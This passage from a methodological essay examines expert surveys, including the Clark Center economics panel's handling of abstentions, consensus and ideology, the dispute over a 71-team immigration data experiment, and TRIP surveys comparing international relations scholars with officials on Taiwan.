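Members can strongly agree, agree, be uncertain, disagree or strongly disagree, and they rate their confidence in the answer from 1 to 10. They can also choose "no opinion" or not reply. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *Ever wish you could commission a quick poll of economic experts*, a blog post from the panel's early days, interprets "uncertain" to mean that the member knows the subject and finds the evidence ambiguous, and "no opinion" to mean that the member does not feel qualified to judge.

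In Gürdal and Torul's 45,983 responses, 17.9 percent fall under "no opinion" or abstention. The overall opinion distribution depends noticeably on what happens to them:

| Treatment of "no opinion" | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as a separate answer | 46.4% | 21.0% | 14.7% | 17.9% |
| Dropped | 56.5% | 25.6% | 17.9% | – |
| Counted as uncertain | 46.4% | 38.9% | 14.7% | – |

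Dropping the abstentions raises the share who agree from under half to over half. The ratio of agreement to disagreement is about 3.2 to 1 in every row, so the treatment of abstentions doesn't affect which side is ahead, but it greatly changes how settled the matter looks.

Researchers who study the panel handle "no opinion" answers in different ways. Gordon and Dahl count them as "uncertain" because the two answers had very similar correlations with the other variables they measured, which is some evidence against the blog's clear distinction between them. Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident?*, exclude "no opinion" answers because they come without a confidence rating.

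Gürdal and Torul's 17.9 percent probably includes many members who never replied. Gordon and Dahl analysed 2,834 answers out of a possible 3,280 (41 members and 80 questions), so about 14 percent were apparently missing. Another 222 answers, about 7 percent of the possible total, had no confidence rating and were presumably "no opinion". Together these make up 20 percent of the possible answers, which is close to 17.9 percent, and two thirds of them are missing replies.

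A soft label should probably treat a missing reply differently from a "no opinion." Gordon and Dahl found no significant relationship between missing replies and the kind of question asked, which suggests that the members were busy. If so, leaving out missing replies does little harm. A member who ticks "no opinion" has looked at the statement and declined to judge it, and a model that reports how experts divide should be able to include such responses.

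### How far members agree

Gordon and Dahl used all the panel's answers up to October 2012 to examine whether economists' views follow the evidence or the camp they belong to. Economists often speak of a "freshwater" school around Chicago, which favours free markets, and a "saltwater" school at coastal universities such as Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, which is more willing to support government intervention.

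Gordon and Dahl found very little open disagreement. Only 6 percent of responses opposed the consensus, and on 32 of the 80 questions none did. But they define consensus generously. When asked whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least 1 percent in 2012, for example, 41 percent of panel members were uncertain and 54 percent disagreed to some degree. Gordon and Dahl count that as consensus because no one agreed. If consensus means the panel's most common answer, which can be "uncertain", 30 percent of responses differ from it.

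Members agreed more where economists had done more research. On questions with a large academic literature, the share of uncertain answers was 25 percentage points lower, and the share of answers against the consensus was 8 points lower, than on questions with none. The panel split almost evenly on whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly stimulate American exports, which had little research behind it at the time. Gordon and Dahl judged the size of each literature themselves, but one would expect this pattern if members were responding to evidence.

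They then looked for camps within the panel. Some members departed from the consensus more often than chance would explain, but members who worked in the same department or had doctorates from the same university were no more likely to agree with each other than other pairs were. Cluster analysis identified only three or four eccentric individuals. On questions where a free-market economist and an interventionist might be expected to differ, the researchers tested whether some members consistently gave the free-market answer and others the opposite. The answers were entirely compatible with a panel that had no such camps.

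Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, reanalysed the panel's answers to almost 200 questions and reached a different conclusion. They used principal components analysis to find the single scale that accounts for the most variation in the answers. It runs from support for free markets to support for government intervention. Members at the free-market end tended to favour school vouchers and doubt the value of public infrastructure spending, while members at the interventionist end tended to approve of the rescue of the car makers and the 2009 stimulus. The scale accounts for 10 to 12 percent of the variation, more than any scale found in 1,000 random reshufflings of the data.

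The scale also matches what is known about the members. Members with Republican government posts or conservative think-tank affiliations lean towards free markets, and faculty at saltwater departments lean the other way. For the 31 members whom the researchers could score separately on earlier and later questions, the two scores correlated at 0.85, so the scale doesn't depend on one set of topics.

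Much of the disagreement between the two papers is about what counts as a division. Cluster analysis detects separate groups, and the panel has none. Many members sit in the middle of the scale, and Van Gunten and colleagues agree that the profession is not polarised. But members' views can differ along the scale without forming separate groups. The papers do contradict each other on departments, where Van Gunten and colleagues have the better test. They sort the seven departments into two types, which makes a modest difference easier to detect in such a small panel than comparing pairs of colleagues does.

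However, the scale leaves almost nine tenths of the variation unexplained. A few more panel members from Chicago or from Berkeley would probably make little difference on most questions, but they could make a good deal of difference on the car bailouts or the minimum wage.

### Ideology and confidence

Kozlowski and Van Gunten asked whether panel members are appropriately confident. They argue that experts should be less confident when colleagues disagree or when the subject is outside their field. They analysed 49 members' answers to 241 questions up to May 2018. They measured how ideological each member was by the member's distance from the middle of the free-market scale, and used a similar calculation to measure how closely each question was tied to the scale.

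Members mostly met the standard. Their confidence averaged 5.9 out of 10. It was lower on questions that divided the panel and about 0.9 points higher on questions in their own fields. The exception was the fifth of questions most closely tied to the ideological scale, where the most ideological fifth of members were 1.2 points more confident than the least ideological fifth. Ideology therefore seems to raise confidence about as much as expertise does. The effect appeared among both free-market and interventionist economists, but not on questions with little ideological content.

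The most ideological members were also less likely to answer "uncertain" on such questions. In the model, their chance of doing so was under 5 percent, compared with roughly 20 percent for the least ideological. This result is partly built into the measure, because the researchers scored ideology from the same answers, with "uncertain" as the midpoint. A member who often answers "uncertain" about bailouts and minimum wages will therefore tend to score as unideological. The finding about confidence is less affected, since the confidence ratings were not used to score ideology.

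These results count against weighting answers by confidence. A member who reports 7 would have about a fifth more influence than one who reports 5.8, and the extra influence would go to the most ideological members on the most ideological questions. Confidence also seems to vary with background. In Gordon and Dahl's data, members with doctorates from Chicago were 1.5 points more confident than those with doctorates from Berkeley, after controlling for expertise and the size of the literature. With so few members, that gap may reflect the personalities of a few people.

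### The minimum wage

In February 2013 the panel considered whether raising the federal minimum wage was desirable, which is mainly a question of policy preference. In September 2015 it considered two statements about the effects of a gradual rise to $15 an hour by 2020: that it would make the employment rate for low-wage workers "substantially lower" than it would otherwise be, and that it would substantially increase the country's total output.

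All three statements are among those most closely tied to Van Gunten and colleagues' free-market scale. Members who expected substantial job losses also tended to think that the Federal Reserve should have raised interest rates earlier and that the Affordable Care Act's costs would outweigh its benefits. So on this subject, estimates of effects still show the political pattern one would expect in preferences. Kozlowski and Van Gunten cite similar evidence from outside the panel. Jelveh and colleagues inferred economists' ideology from the language of their articles and found that it predicted the economists' estimates of quantities that matter for minimum wage policy. Economists' outlook may affect how they read the evidence, but the evidence could also affect their outlook, since someone who becomes convinced that minimum wages destroy jobs has a reason to trust markets more.

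A panel restricted to seven universities might answer differently from economists at large, or from labour economists. But small differences in wording can produce a gap between two surveys even if the respondents hold identical views. Suppose that 20 percent of economists expect a higher minimum wage to cost no jobs, 50 percent expect it to cost a few and 30 percent expect it to cost many. Then 80 percent would agree that it would reduce employment at all, but only 30 percent would agree with the panel's wording, that employment would be "substantially lower". A reader who compared the two results might wrongly conclude that elite economists were much less worried about job losses than other economists.

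The word "substantially" was also vaguer in 2015 than it is now, so members who answered the $15 statement had to decide for themselves how large an effect it meant. In September 2022 the Clark Center began using only two terms for the size of an effect. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, "substantial" means large enough to make a difference that matters for the behaviour involved, and "measurable" means that the direction is clear even if experts might disagree about whether the effect is substantial.

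Differences in date also limit comparisons between surveys. Because of inflation, respondents asked about a $15 minimum wage several years after 2020 would be judging a smaller real increase than respondents in 2020, and they would have more studies to draw on.

The panel includes labour economists, and Van Gunten and colleagues found no clear difference between their position on the free-market scale and that of other members. This is weak evidence that the generalists agree with the specialists, because the scale measures their outlook across all topics. The analysis also had just 47 members, so it would detect only a large difference.

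### Disputes over the panel

On any given question, most members are answering outside their specialism, and Collins and Evans would then treat them much like other citizens. Gordon and Dahl found that specialists in the topic were about as likely as other members to reject the consensus and only slightly less likely to be uncertain, which suggests that answering outside one's specialism matters less than one might expect. However, pairs of members with the same specialism agreed more than other pairs did, so specialists may see some things that the panel as a whole does not.

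Other critics, such as Van Gunten and colleagues, note that the panel has no "heterodox" economists, who reject much of the standard approach, and no members of the Austrian school, which is deeply sceptical of government planning. They think including these economists might have widened the range of opinion. Including them would also raise the problem of how many to include, because giving every school equal weight would make a very small minority of the profession look like a large one.

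Members' politics are harder to assess. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias*, reports that Anil Kashyap, one of the panel's organisers, told him there was no public data on them. Outsiders therefore have to trust the organisers' claim to have chosen Democrats, Republicans and independents. Van Gunten and colleagues had to infer members' politics from government posts and think-tank affiliations, and identified only five members on the right. Caplan's impression is that the panel leans heavily Democratic. He suggests that the organisers disclose members' allegiances, and perhaps reweight the answers to match the public's party mix. He also suggests asking about policies that politicians will start debating in five or ten years, before members have taken sides.

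Caplan applies his objection to two questions about the 2009 stimulus. The panel's members mostly agreed that it had reduced unemployment, with 92 percent saying so. More than half thought that its benefits exceeded its costs, a third were uncertain, and fewer than a sixth disagreed. Caplan says that a panel of non-experts with two Democrats for every Republican would have given much the same answers. That is plausible for the question about costs and benefits, but it doesn't fit the question about unemployment, because only about 67 percent of such a panel would have agreed if it had split along party lines. At least some of the economists must have given an answer inconvenient for their party.

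The panel's defenders have cases like this in mind. The economist Justin Wolfers, writing for Freakonomics, was struck by how often such a varied group agrees on issues that sharply divide politicians in Washington. Caplan accepts part of the argument. In a different survey, of American economists and the public, he found that a strong consensus among economists remained after he controlled for party and ideology. The same survey also offers the critics some support. Bet On It's *Me on Economists' Ideological Divide* reports that where economists did disagree, political ideology was the leading correlate.

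The strength of the panel's agreement as evidence depends partly on the questions. Van Gunten and colleagues complain of "softball" statements, such as those on the benefits of free trade, the drawbacks of the gold standard and the impossibility of predicting the stock market. On 30 percent of the questions they examined, no member took the side opposite to the most common answer. A high average rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence about economists, because the organisers could raise or lower it by choosing different topics. Agreement on a particular disputed question is more informative.

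Agreement among the panel's members is also less informative than the same agreement among 40 unconnected people, for the reason Goldman gives about followers. The members work in seven departments, and Van Gunten and colleagues found that members who write with the same co-authors tend to have similar positions on the free-market scale. They may choose like-minded colleagues or influence one another, and the study does not distinguish between the two. Shared outlook is a less likely explanation when members from opposite ends of the scale give the same answer, so it would be useful for the panel to report when that happens.

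## The politics of academic fields and a disputed experiment on immigration research

Caplan has the impression that the Clark Center panel leans Democratic, which would be unsurprising because most American academic fields do. It is harder to establish whether a field's politics affects its members' conclusions. In January 2026, an analysis of 71 research teams working on the same immigration data seemed to show that it does, but a reanalysis later that year found the result fragile.

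### How far the fields lean

Researchers often measure academics' politics by looking them up in voter registers. For *Faculty Voter Registration in Economics, History, Journalism, Law, and Psychology* (2016), Langbert, Quain and Klein looked up 7,243 professors at 40 leading American universities. They found 3,623 registered Democrats and 314 registered Republicans, a ratio of 11.5 to one. Langbert's *Homogeneous* (2018) did the same for leading liberal arts colleges, which mostly teach undergraduates. The table gives the number of registered Democrats per registered Republican.

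| Field | Leading universities, 2016 | Liberal arts colleges, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Political science | not covered | 8.2 |
| Law | 8.6 | not covered |
| Psychology | 17.4 | 16.8 |
| History | 33.5 | 17.4 |
| Sociology | not covered | 43.8 |

Ratios exaggerate the differences between lopsided fields. The 2016 ratio of Democrats to Republicans was more than seven times as high in history as in economics, but Democrats made up 97 percent of the historians registered with either party, compared with 82 percent of the economists.

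These ratios also leave out everyone who was not registered with either party. In the 2016 study that was 3,306 people, or 46 percent of those looked up. Some had not registered at all, some had registered without choosing a party, and the researchers could not find others. Registered Democrats therefore made up half of the professors, although a ratio of 11.5 to one might suggest 92 percent. The ratio is still a fair summary if the missing professors divide politically like the rest, but it overstates the imbalance if many of them are moderates, or conservatives who would rather not be on a public list.

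The choice of institutions matters too. *The Social and Political Views of American Professors* (Gross and Simmons, 2007) surveyed professors at all kinds of institutions, including community colleges. About 51 percent called themselves Democrats and 14 percent Republicans, a ratio of less than four to one. The survey classed 44 percent as liberal, 46 percent as moderate and 9 percent as conservative, but it counted people who leaned only slightly either way as moderates. It is also much older than the registration studies, so some of the difference may reflect change over time.

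Nobody can calculate the same ratio for Europe, where most countries have several large parties and no public register of party supporters. Researchers rely instead on what people say about their own views. Van de Werfhorst's *Are universities left-wing bastions?* (2020) found that European professors were more left-leaning and more culturally liberal than other professionals, but that their opinions varied as much as those within other professions. European academics lean in the same direction as American ones, but the two sets of figures don't show which group leans further.

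### A skewed panel and biased conclusions

A panel can be politically skewed without any of its members reasoning badly. Suppose that 80 percent of Democrats but only 30 percent of Republicans in some profession favour a policy, because the two groups weigh its gains and losses differently. A panel with equal numbers of each would be 55 percent in favour. The figure would be 71 percent at the economists' ratio of 4.5 Democrats to one Republican, and 79 percent at the historians' ratio of 33.5 to one. Most of the increase has already occurred at the economists' ratio, so even a field with a modest ratio by academic standards can give a very different distribution of policy preferences from an evenly divided panel.

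Surveying more Democrats than Republicans, or the reverse, distorts estimates of a policy's effects only if respondents' politics are related to their conclusions about those effects. If 60 percent of the Democrats and 60 percent of the Republicans expect a policy to reduce unemployment, the pooled share is 60 percent whatever the ratio of Democrats to Republicans. The number of Democrats in a field cannot show whether politics and conclusions are related.

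Some evidence comes from experiments on peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers before publication. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two. In 1975, Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two versions of a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. The versions differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had higher well-being. In 2022, Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to assess a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups. The researchers rated the same research design more highly when the study's conclusion suited left-liberal views.

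Both experiments concern how academics judge other people's work. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022), in *Political Language in Economics*, looked instead at whether economists' politics predict their own results. The ideology they inferred from the wording of articles predicted estimates of how much top earners' reported incomes fall when tax rates rise, as well as estimates relevant to the minimum wage. The best top tax rate is 84 percent using the most left-wing authors' estimate and 58 percent using the most right-wing authors'. But economists choose their own data and questions, so left-wing and right-wing authors may have been studying different things. Borjas and Breznau had an unusual opportunity to avoid this problem.

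### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Their data come from an earlier experiment. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues designed it to find out how much results vary when different people analyse the same data, and reported it in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022). In 2018, they invited teams of up to three researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes, and 158 researchers in 71 teams took part. About 55 percent were sociologists and 27 percent political scientists.

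Before any analysis, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws in their country of residence should be made tougher or relaxed, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6. Nobody chose 0, and 7.7 percent, about 12 people, chose 1 or 2.

The teams first reproduced a 2014 study by Brady and Finnigan, which had found that immigration had no effect on support for social programmes in 17 countries. They then extended the analysis in whatever way they thought best. They all had the same five rounds of an international survey from 1985 to 2016, which asked whether the government should be responsible for providing things such as health care, housing and a decent living for the unemployed. They also had figures on immigration and other national conditions.

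Together they submitted 1,253 regression models, statistical formulas that relate support for social programmes to immigration while allowing for other differences between people and countries. The organisers expressed every result as the change in support when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Most results were close to zero, but in a tenth of them support fell by 7.1 points or more, and in another tenth it rose by at least 5.2 points.

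Breznau and colleagues originally concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain this variation. Borjas and Breznau disagree because the original analysis held constant the modelling choices that each team had made. They are right that controlling for a step between a cause and its effect can hide a real effect. If researchers who favour immigration tend to choose methods that make its effects look better, comparing only teams that used the same methods would hide the influence of their views.

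They classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6. They classed any other team as anti-immigration if at least one member had answered 1 or 2, and as moderate if none had. This gave 31 pro-immigration teams, nine anti-immigration teams and 31 moderate ones. On average, pro-immigration teams found that support rose by 1.4 points, while moderate teams found that it fell by 0.8 points and anti-immigration teams that it fell by 1.9.

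Borjas and Breznau put the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams at 8.5 points, with a standard error of 3.1, after adjusting for academic discipline, statistical skill, experience of the topic and team size, and giving each team equal weight. The effect would be large if real, at about two thirds of the distance between the lowest and highest tenths of results. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 2.4 to 14.6 points.

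Extreme results show a similar pattern, but there are few of them. Among the anti-immigration teams' results, 11.9 percent were statistically significant and in the lowest tenth of all results, compared with 2.8 percent for the pro-immigration teams. Each percentage represents about 16 models, because the anti-immigration teams submitted 134 models and the pro-immigration teams 575.

### How the choice of model might carry politics

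Borjas and Breznau trace most of the gap to five choices. Teams had to decide whether to combine the survey's questions about different programmes into one measure, and whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net arrivals per year. They also chose whether to use a multilevel model, which accounts for similarities among people surveyed in the same country and year. Finally, they decided whether to include every available country and whether to use the 2016 survey.

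Taken separately, these choices differed little between the camps. For example, 24 percent of the anti-immigration teams' models and 25 percent of the pro-immigration teams' models used all the available countries. Borjas and Breznau say that the combinations of choices matter. The teams used 58 combinations. Only anti-immigration teams used those with the most negative average results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the most positive.

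To measure how much this explains, they replaced each model's result with the average for all models that used the same combination. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams in these averages was 5.8 points, or 68 percent of the 8.5-point gap in the actual results. When they measured each team's politics by the share of its members in each camp, the five choices accounted for 54 percent.

These percentages probably overstate how much the choices explain. If only one team used a combination, the combination's average is that team's own result, so the combination appears to explain the result perfectly. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, this could easily be common. A better test would calculate each average only from other teams' models, which is impossible for combinations that no other team tried.

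Other participants also reviewed descriptions of the models without knowing who had proposed them or what results they had produced. Moderate teams' models scored highest, at 0.35 standard deviations above the average, followed by anti-immigration teams' models at 0.03 and pro-immigration teams' at −0.33. Borjas and Breznau take this as a sign that ideology lowers the quality of research. They also accept a more charitable reading, in which reviewers preferred conventional models and an unconventional one might be closer to the truth.

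The result does not look like ordinary confirmation bias, in which people find what they expect. Most participants (55 percent) expected immigration to reduce support for social programmes somewhat, but this expectation was almost unrelated to their views on immigration policy (correlation −0.08) and did not significantly predict what their teams found. If Borjas and Breznau are right, what researchers wanted affected their results more than what they expected.

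Supporters of immigration may not all want the same result, though. Borjas and Breznau treat higher support for social programmes as a sign of social cohesion, and so as good news about immigration. A reader commenting on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. The sociologists and political scientists in the experiment probably included few such people, but a question about crime or wages would have been a clearer test.

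### The reanalysis by Auspurg and Brüderl

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the link with ideology is an artefact of three modelling decisions. Their main objection is to the adjustment for academic discipline.

Borjas and Breznau sorted teams into categories by the lead author's discipline and the team's mix of disciplines. Adjusting for these categories means comparing teams only with others in the same category, so a team that is alone in its category cannot influence the estimated effect of ideology. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this happened to four teams with 80 results between them, and those results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they changed the coding so that the four teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

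They call the original coding an error. An earlier version of their abstract said that data from the four teams "were excluded". The later version says "effectively excluded", which is more accurate because the teams stayed in the dataset. Four teams and 80 results are only about 6 percent of the total, but they can matter a good deal when one side of the comparison has just nine teams.

Auspurg and Brüderl also object that Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and weighted the models differently from the 2022 paper, although Breznau worked on both papers. With the 2022 paper's methods, the effect of ideology was again indistinguishable from zero.

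The adjustment for discipline matters even apart from the four teams. Borjas and Breznau (2026) report in *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* that, without any adjustments, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was about 5 points and not statistically significant. It rose to about 10 points and became highly significant when they adjusted for discipline alone. When they used the teams' average attitudes instead of dividing teams into camps, the unadjusted effect was practically zero.

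An adjustment can legitimately reveal a hidden effect. Here is an invented example:

| | Pro-immigration teams | Anti-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|
| Average result among sociologists | +2 | 0 |
| Average result among economists | +6 | +4 |
| Share of teams that are sociologists | 75% | 25% |
| Overall average | +3 | +3 |

Within each discipline, pro-immigration teams report results 2 points higher. The overall averages are the same because most pro-immigration teams are in the discipline that tends to get lower results, a pattern statisticians call suppression.

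Borjas and Breznau justify adjusting for discipline by arguing that academic training may affect both researchers' politics and their methods. That is plausible, but it does not explain why differences between disciplines should hide the effect of ideology rather than exaggerate it. Auspurg and Brüderl, whom *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes at length, argue that such suppression is rare and often means that a model is wrong. Their general warning does not show that the model is wrong here, but the burden of proof is mainly on Borjas and Breznau because their result depends heavily on the adjustment.

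### The authors' reply and what remains in dispute

Borjas and Breznau have not withdrawn anything. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), they deny that there was a coding error and say the comment contains no new evidence requiring a correction. They also note the original article acknowledged its small sample and its use of data collected for another purpose.

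The supplement gives them some support on coding. When they replaced the detailed categories with the lead author's discipline alone, the gap fell to 6.8 points but remained significant. They also ran 883 versions of the analysis, and 88 percent showed a significant effect of ideology at the 10 percent threshold. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions, and 81 showed no significant effect.

Both counts can be correct, because each describes a set of models that its authors chose. Borjas and Breznau varied the analyses in their own article, while Auspurg and Brüderl varied the discipline coding and weights that they thought had produced the result. The percentage of models that show an effect therefore depends on who chose the models, much as the percentage of experts who favour a law depends on who drew up the sampling frame. Auspurg had a similar dispute with Ganslmeier and Vlandas the year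 before. In *Reply to Auspurg* (2025), they objected to her proposal to count only "justified" models, arguing that researchers disagree about which models are justified.

In an earlier online version of the reply, Borjas and Breznau say that Auspurg and Brüderl have rechecked more than ten studies and found fault with every one, which they take as a sign that the critics may be biased too. If half of all published results were robust, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about one in a thousand. However, people who recheck studies usually pick ones that already look doubtful, so a long run of failures isn't surprising. The critics' record also has no bearing on whether the four teams should count.

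The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The new rule in economics* (2026), criticised how the article and reply mark significance. The article puts a star beside results that would arise by chance less than 10 percent of the time, and a table in the reply extends this to 20 percent. Readers of his blog replied that economists have long used the 10 percent standard, and Gelman criticised the 20 percent one more sharply. He thinks even a weak estimate is some evidence about the direction of an effect, and that missing a threshold does not show the effect is zero. But this holds only if nobody selected the estimate from among several, and the dispute here is largely about selection.

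Neither the experiment nor the reanalysis proves whether politics biases immigration research. Nine anti-immigration teams are too few to rule out a substantial effect, and some researchers may have hidden restrictive views because they knew the organisers would see their answers. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* has a defensible title, but it goes too far in suggesting that the study may have shown the opposite of what Borjas and Breznau claimed.

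More analysis of the same 71 teams is unlikely to settle the dispute. A new experiment would need many more researchers who favour tighter immigration laws, and its organisers would have to fix the discipline categories and weights before seeing any results. They should also record the models that teams tried and discarded, because, as Borjas and Breznau acknowledge, the existing data don't show whether researchers kept searching until they found a result they liked.

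### Changing the name attached to a statement

Borjas and Breznau could not randomly assign researchers' politics, so they could only compare people who already differed. In *Who said or what said*, Javdani and Chang (2023) instead randomised the name attached to a statement, which might trigger political reactions. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists on various topics. For each statement, they randomly assigned each participant to see a mainstream economist named as the source, a less mainstream or non-mainstream figure with a different ideology, or no name. Participants did not know that the names varied.

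Economists agreed less with the same statement when it carried the less mainstream name or no name. Yet 82 percent of them said people should judge a statement only by its content.

Being influenced by a name need not be bias, because a name can be useful evidence. Someone unsure about a claim in monetary economics may reasonably give it more credit if a leading monetary economist made it. Javdani and Chang tested this explanation. If participants were using names as information, specialists should have relied on them less than other economists did, because they already knew the subject. But the names affected specialists and non-specialists similarly. Removing or changing the name also had no effect on how confident participants were in their answers. The effect on agreement differed substantially between economists on the left and on the right, and it also varied by gender, country and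 research area.

These results count against a purely rational explanation, but they do not show that all of the effect was ideological. Agreement also fell when no name was given, so at least part of the difference came from added agreement with famous mainstream economists rather than reduced agreement with dissenters. Deference to authority would produce the same result. A name can also change what a statement seems to mean. A remark about the failures of markets may sound like a call for modest regulation from one economist and like a rejection of capitalism from another. The difference between left and right is the best evidence for an ideological component, since deference alone would not obviously produce it.

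The experiment tested how economists react to short quotations, not how they analyse data or estimate the effects of a law. Expert panels rarely attach names to the statements they ask about, so they would mostly avoid this problem. But a question that mentions the politician or party behind a policy could provoke a similar reaction. A panel's organisers could check by showing half the members a version without the name.

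### Whether evidence or self-selection explains the skew

A field may lean to one side because its members have looked at the evidence and changed their minds. Researchers who study a policy for years may come to support it because it works, and if one party also supports it, the researchers will look partisan. People may also choose fields that suit the views they already have. A student who is angry about inequality may be drawn to sociology, and one who admires markets to economics or a career in business. Neither explanation requires anyone to reason badly or discriminate against colleagues, although discrimination could add to the skew.

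If evidence changed the Clark Center panel members' minds, Caplan's proposal to reweight the panel to match the public's party mix would discard some of what they learned. It would lose much less if they held the same views before they studied economics, because we could then infer little about the evidence from their party affiliations.

The registration figures suggest that evidence is not the whole explanation. In Langbert's 2018 study, English departments had 48 registered Democrats for every Republican, compared with 5.5 in economics. English professors do not generally study the effects of taxes or immigration laws, so policy research is unlikely to have made them so much more Democratic than economists. Jelveh and colleagues found that economists' predicted politics also differed considerably by research area. This could reflect self-selection, but economists might also adopt the outlook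 of the area they work in.

A better study would follow the same people from before graduate school until well into their careers, including those who left. If self-selection explains the skew, new students should already lean about as far as their professors. If evidence explains it, their views should change during training, mainly on the subjects they study. For example, reading the research on minimum wages might change a labour economist's view of minimum wages, but it would give them no reason to change their view of abortion. A survey that compared students with professors at one moment could not show whether anyone's views had changed, because students who disagreed with the prevailing view might leave before becoming professors.

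Researchers could also track how specialists' views change after an important new study. If the findings are persuasive, specialists on the left and the right should both move toward them, even when that is awkward for their own side. Researchers could compare countries too. American and European specialists read much of the same research but live under different party systems, so agreement between them on a policy's effects would be hard to attribute to party loyalty.

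The same uncertainty affects the immigration experiment. The organisers recorded participants' attitudes before the analysis began, but many participants had already taught or published on immigration or social policy. Some may have favoured relaxed laws because earlier research had convinced them that immigration does little harm, and the same research may have taught them which models to use. Their attitudes could then be linked to their results even if nobody had adjusted the analysis to suit a political preference.

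## Foreign policy as judged by scholars and by officials

Most of the evidence so far compares academics with other academics. In foreign policy, academics can also be compared with practitioners, because an American research project has asked international relations professors and senior government officials some of the same questions.

### Who answers the TRIP surveys

The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, has surveyed scholars since 2004. TRIP's *Faculty Surveys* defines the sampling frame as everyone affiliated with a political science department or public policy school who teaches or studies issues that cross international borders. During crises TRIP also runs short "snap polls" of the American scholars, whom its *Snap Poll Methodology* calls "the most educated IR [international relations] experts in the country".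 But the frame is broad. In *TRIP Snap Poll 17 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2022), which covered Ukraine and Taiwan, 32 of the 857 people who named their field said they were not IR scholars, and only 74 of 841 worked mainly on East Asia.

TRIP has also surveyed officials three times. According to TRIP's *Policymaker Surveys*, the first survey, in 2011, covered national security officials who had served under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush. The second, in the winter of 2017–18, added trade and development officials and drew 625 replies. Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) describe the most recent in *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*. They used government directories to list policy posts at assistant or deputy director level and above, then looked for people who had held them under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump.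 Many respondents had probably already left government, since seven in ten of those who gave their age were 55 or older.

| Survey | Contacted | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars in the US, 2004 | 2,320 | 1,084 | 47% |
| Scholars in 32 countries, 2014 | 12,602 | 5,139 | 41% |
| Scholars in the US, March 2022 | 4,598 | 866 | 19% |
| Scholars in the US, March 2026 | 6,088 | 949 | 16% |
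| Officials, 2011 | 915 | 234 | about 25% |
| Officials, November 2022 to January 2023 | 3,579 | 291 | 8% |

Who signs the invitation seems to matter. *2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch 2013) describes the signature of Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, as indispensable to its high response rate. But a well-known signatory may also attract people who share his outlook. TRIP can check which scholars are missing by comparing respondents with everyone on its list. In March 2022, full professors made up 42 percent of respondents and 34 percent of the list. The officials' survey has no comparable check, although its low response rate makes the need greater.

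TRIP has since added lists of journalists and of staff at think tanks and non-governmental organisations (TRIP, *Funders & Partners*). In a TRIP blog post (2020), student assistants describe collecting think-tank employees' contact details and deciding whom to include, so the sampling frame depended partly on their judgement.

### Taiwan and NATO

Scholars and officials received the same list of actions the United States could take if China attacked Taiwan, and could select as many as they thought it should take.

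| Response to an attack | Scholars, March 2022 | Officials, winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Place sanctions on China's government or leaders | 94% | 94% |
| Send more arms to Taiwan | 83% | 92% |
| Deploy US forces to the region | 72% | 78% |
| Launch cyber attacks on Chinese forces | 49% | 63% |
| Impose a no-fly zone | 30% | 43% |
| Begin direct military operations against Chinese forces | 18% | 22% |
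| Stop buying Chinese computers and electrical machinery | 81% | 71% |
| Take in Taiwanese refugees | 93% | 74% |

Officials were more willing to supply or threaten force, and scholars were more willing to boycott Chinese goods and admit refugees. But the two groups fell on opposite sides of 50 percent only on cyber attacks, where support among scholars was less than a percentage point below half. Counting every respondent equally gives 52 percent in favour of cyber attacks, because scholars outnumber officials by more than three to one. Weighting the two groups equally gives 56 percent.

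The four-point gap between scholars and officials on direct military operations is small enough to be chance. When Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues varied the order of the Taiwan questions, scholars' support for direct operations differed by more, at 15 percent in one order and 22 percent in the other. That difference might also be chance, since they compared nine answers, but it is a reason not to give the gap between professions much weight.

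Scholars and officials were closer still on whether China would use force against Taiwan within a year. Seven percent of each group said yes, while 71 percent of scholars and 75 percent of officials said no. The other 22 percent of scholars and 18 percent of officials did not know. Regional expertise made more difference than profession, since 82 percent of scholars with expertise on East Asia said no, compared with 68 percent of other scholars. The form of the question also mattered. Avey and colleagues asked about half of the officials to rate the chance from 0 to 100 instead, and 16 percent of them put it at 50 or higher. China did not attack in either period, so the most common answer was right in both groups.

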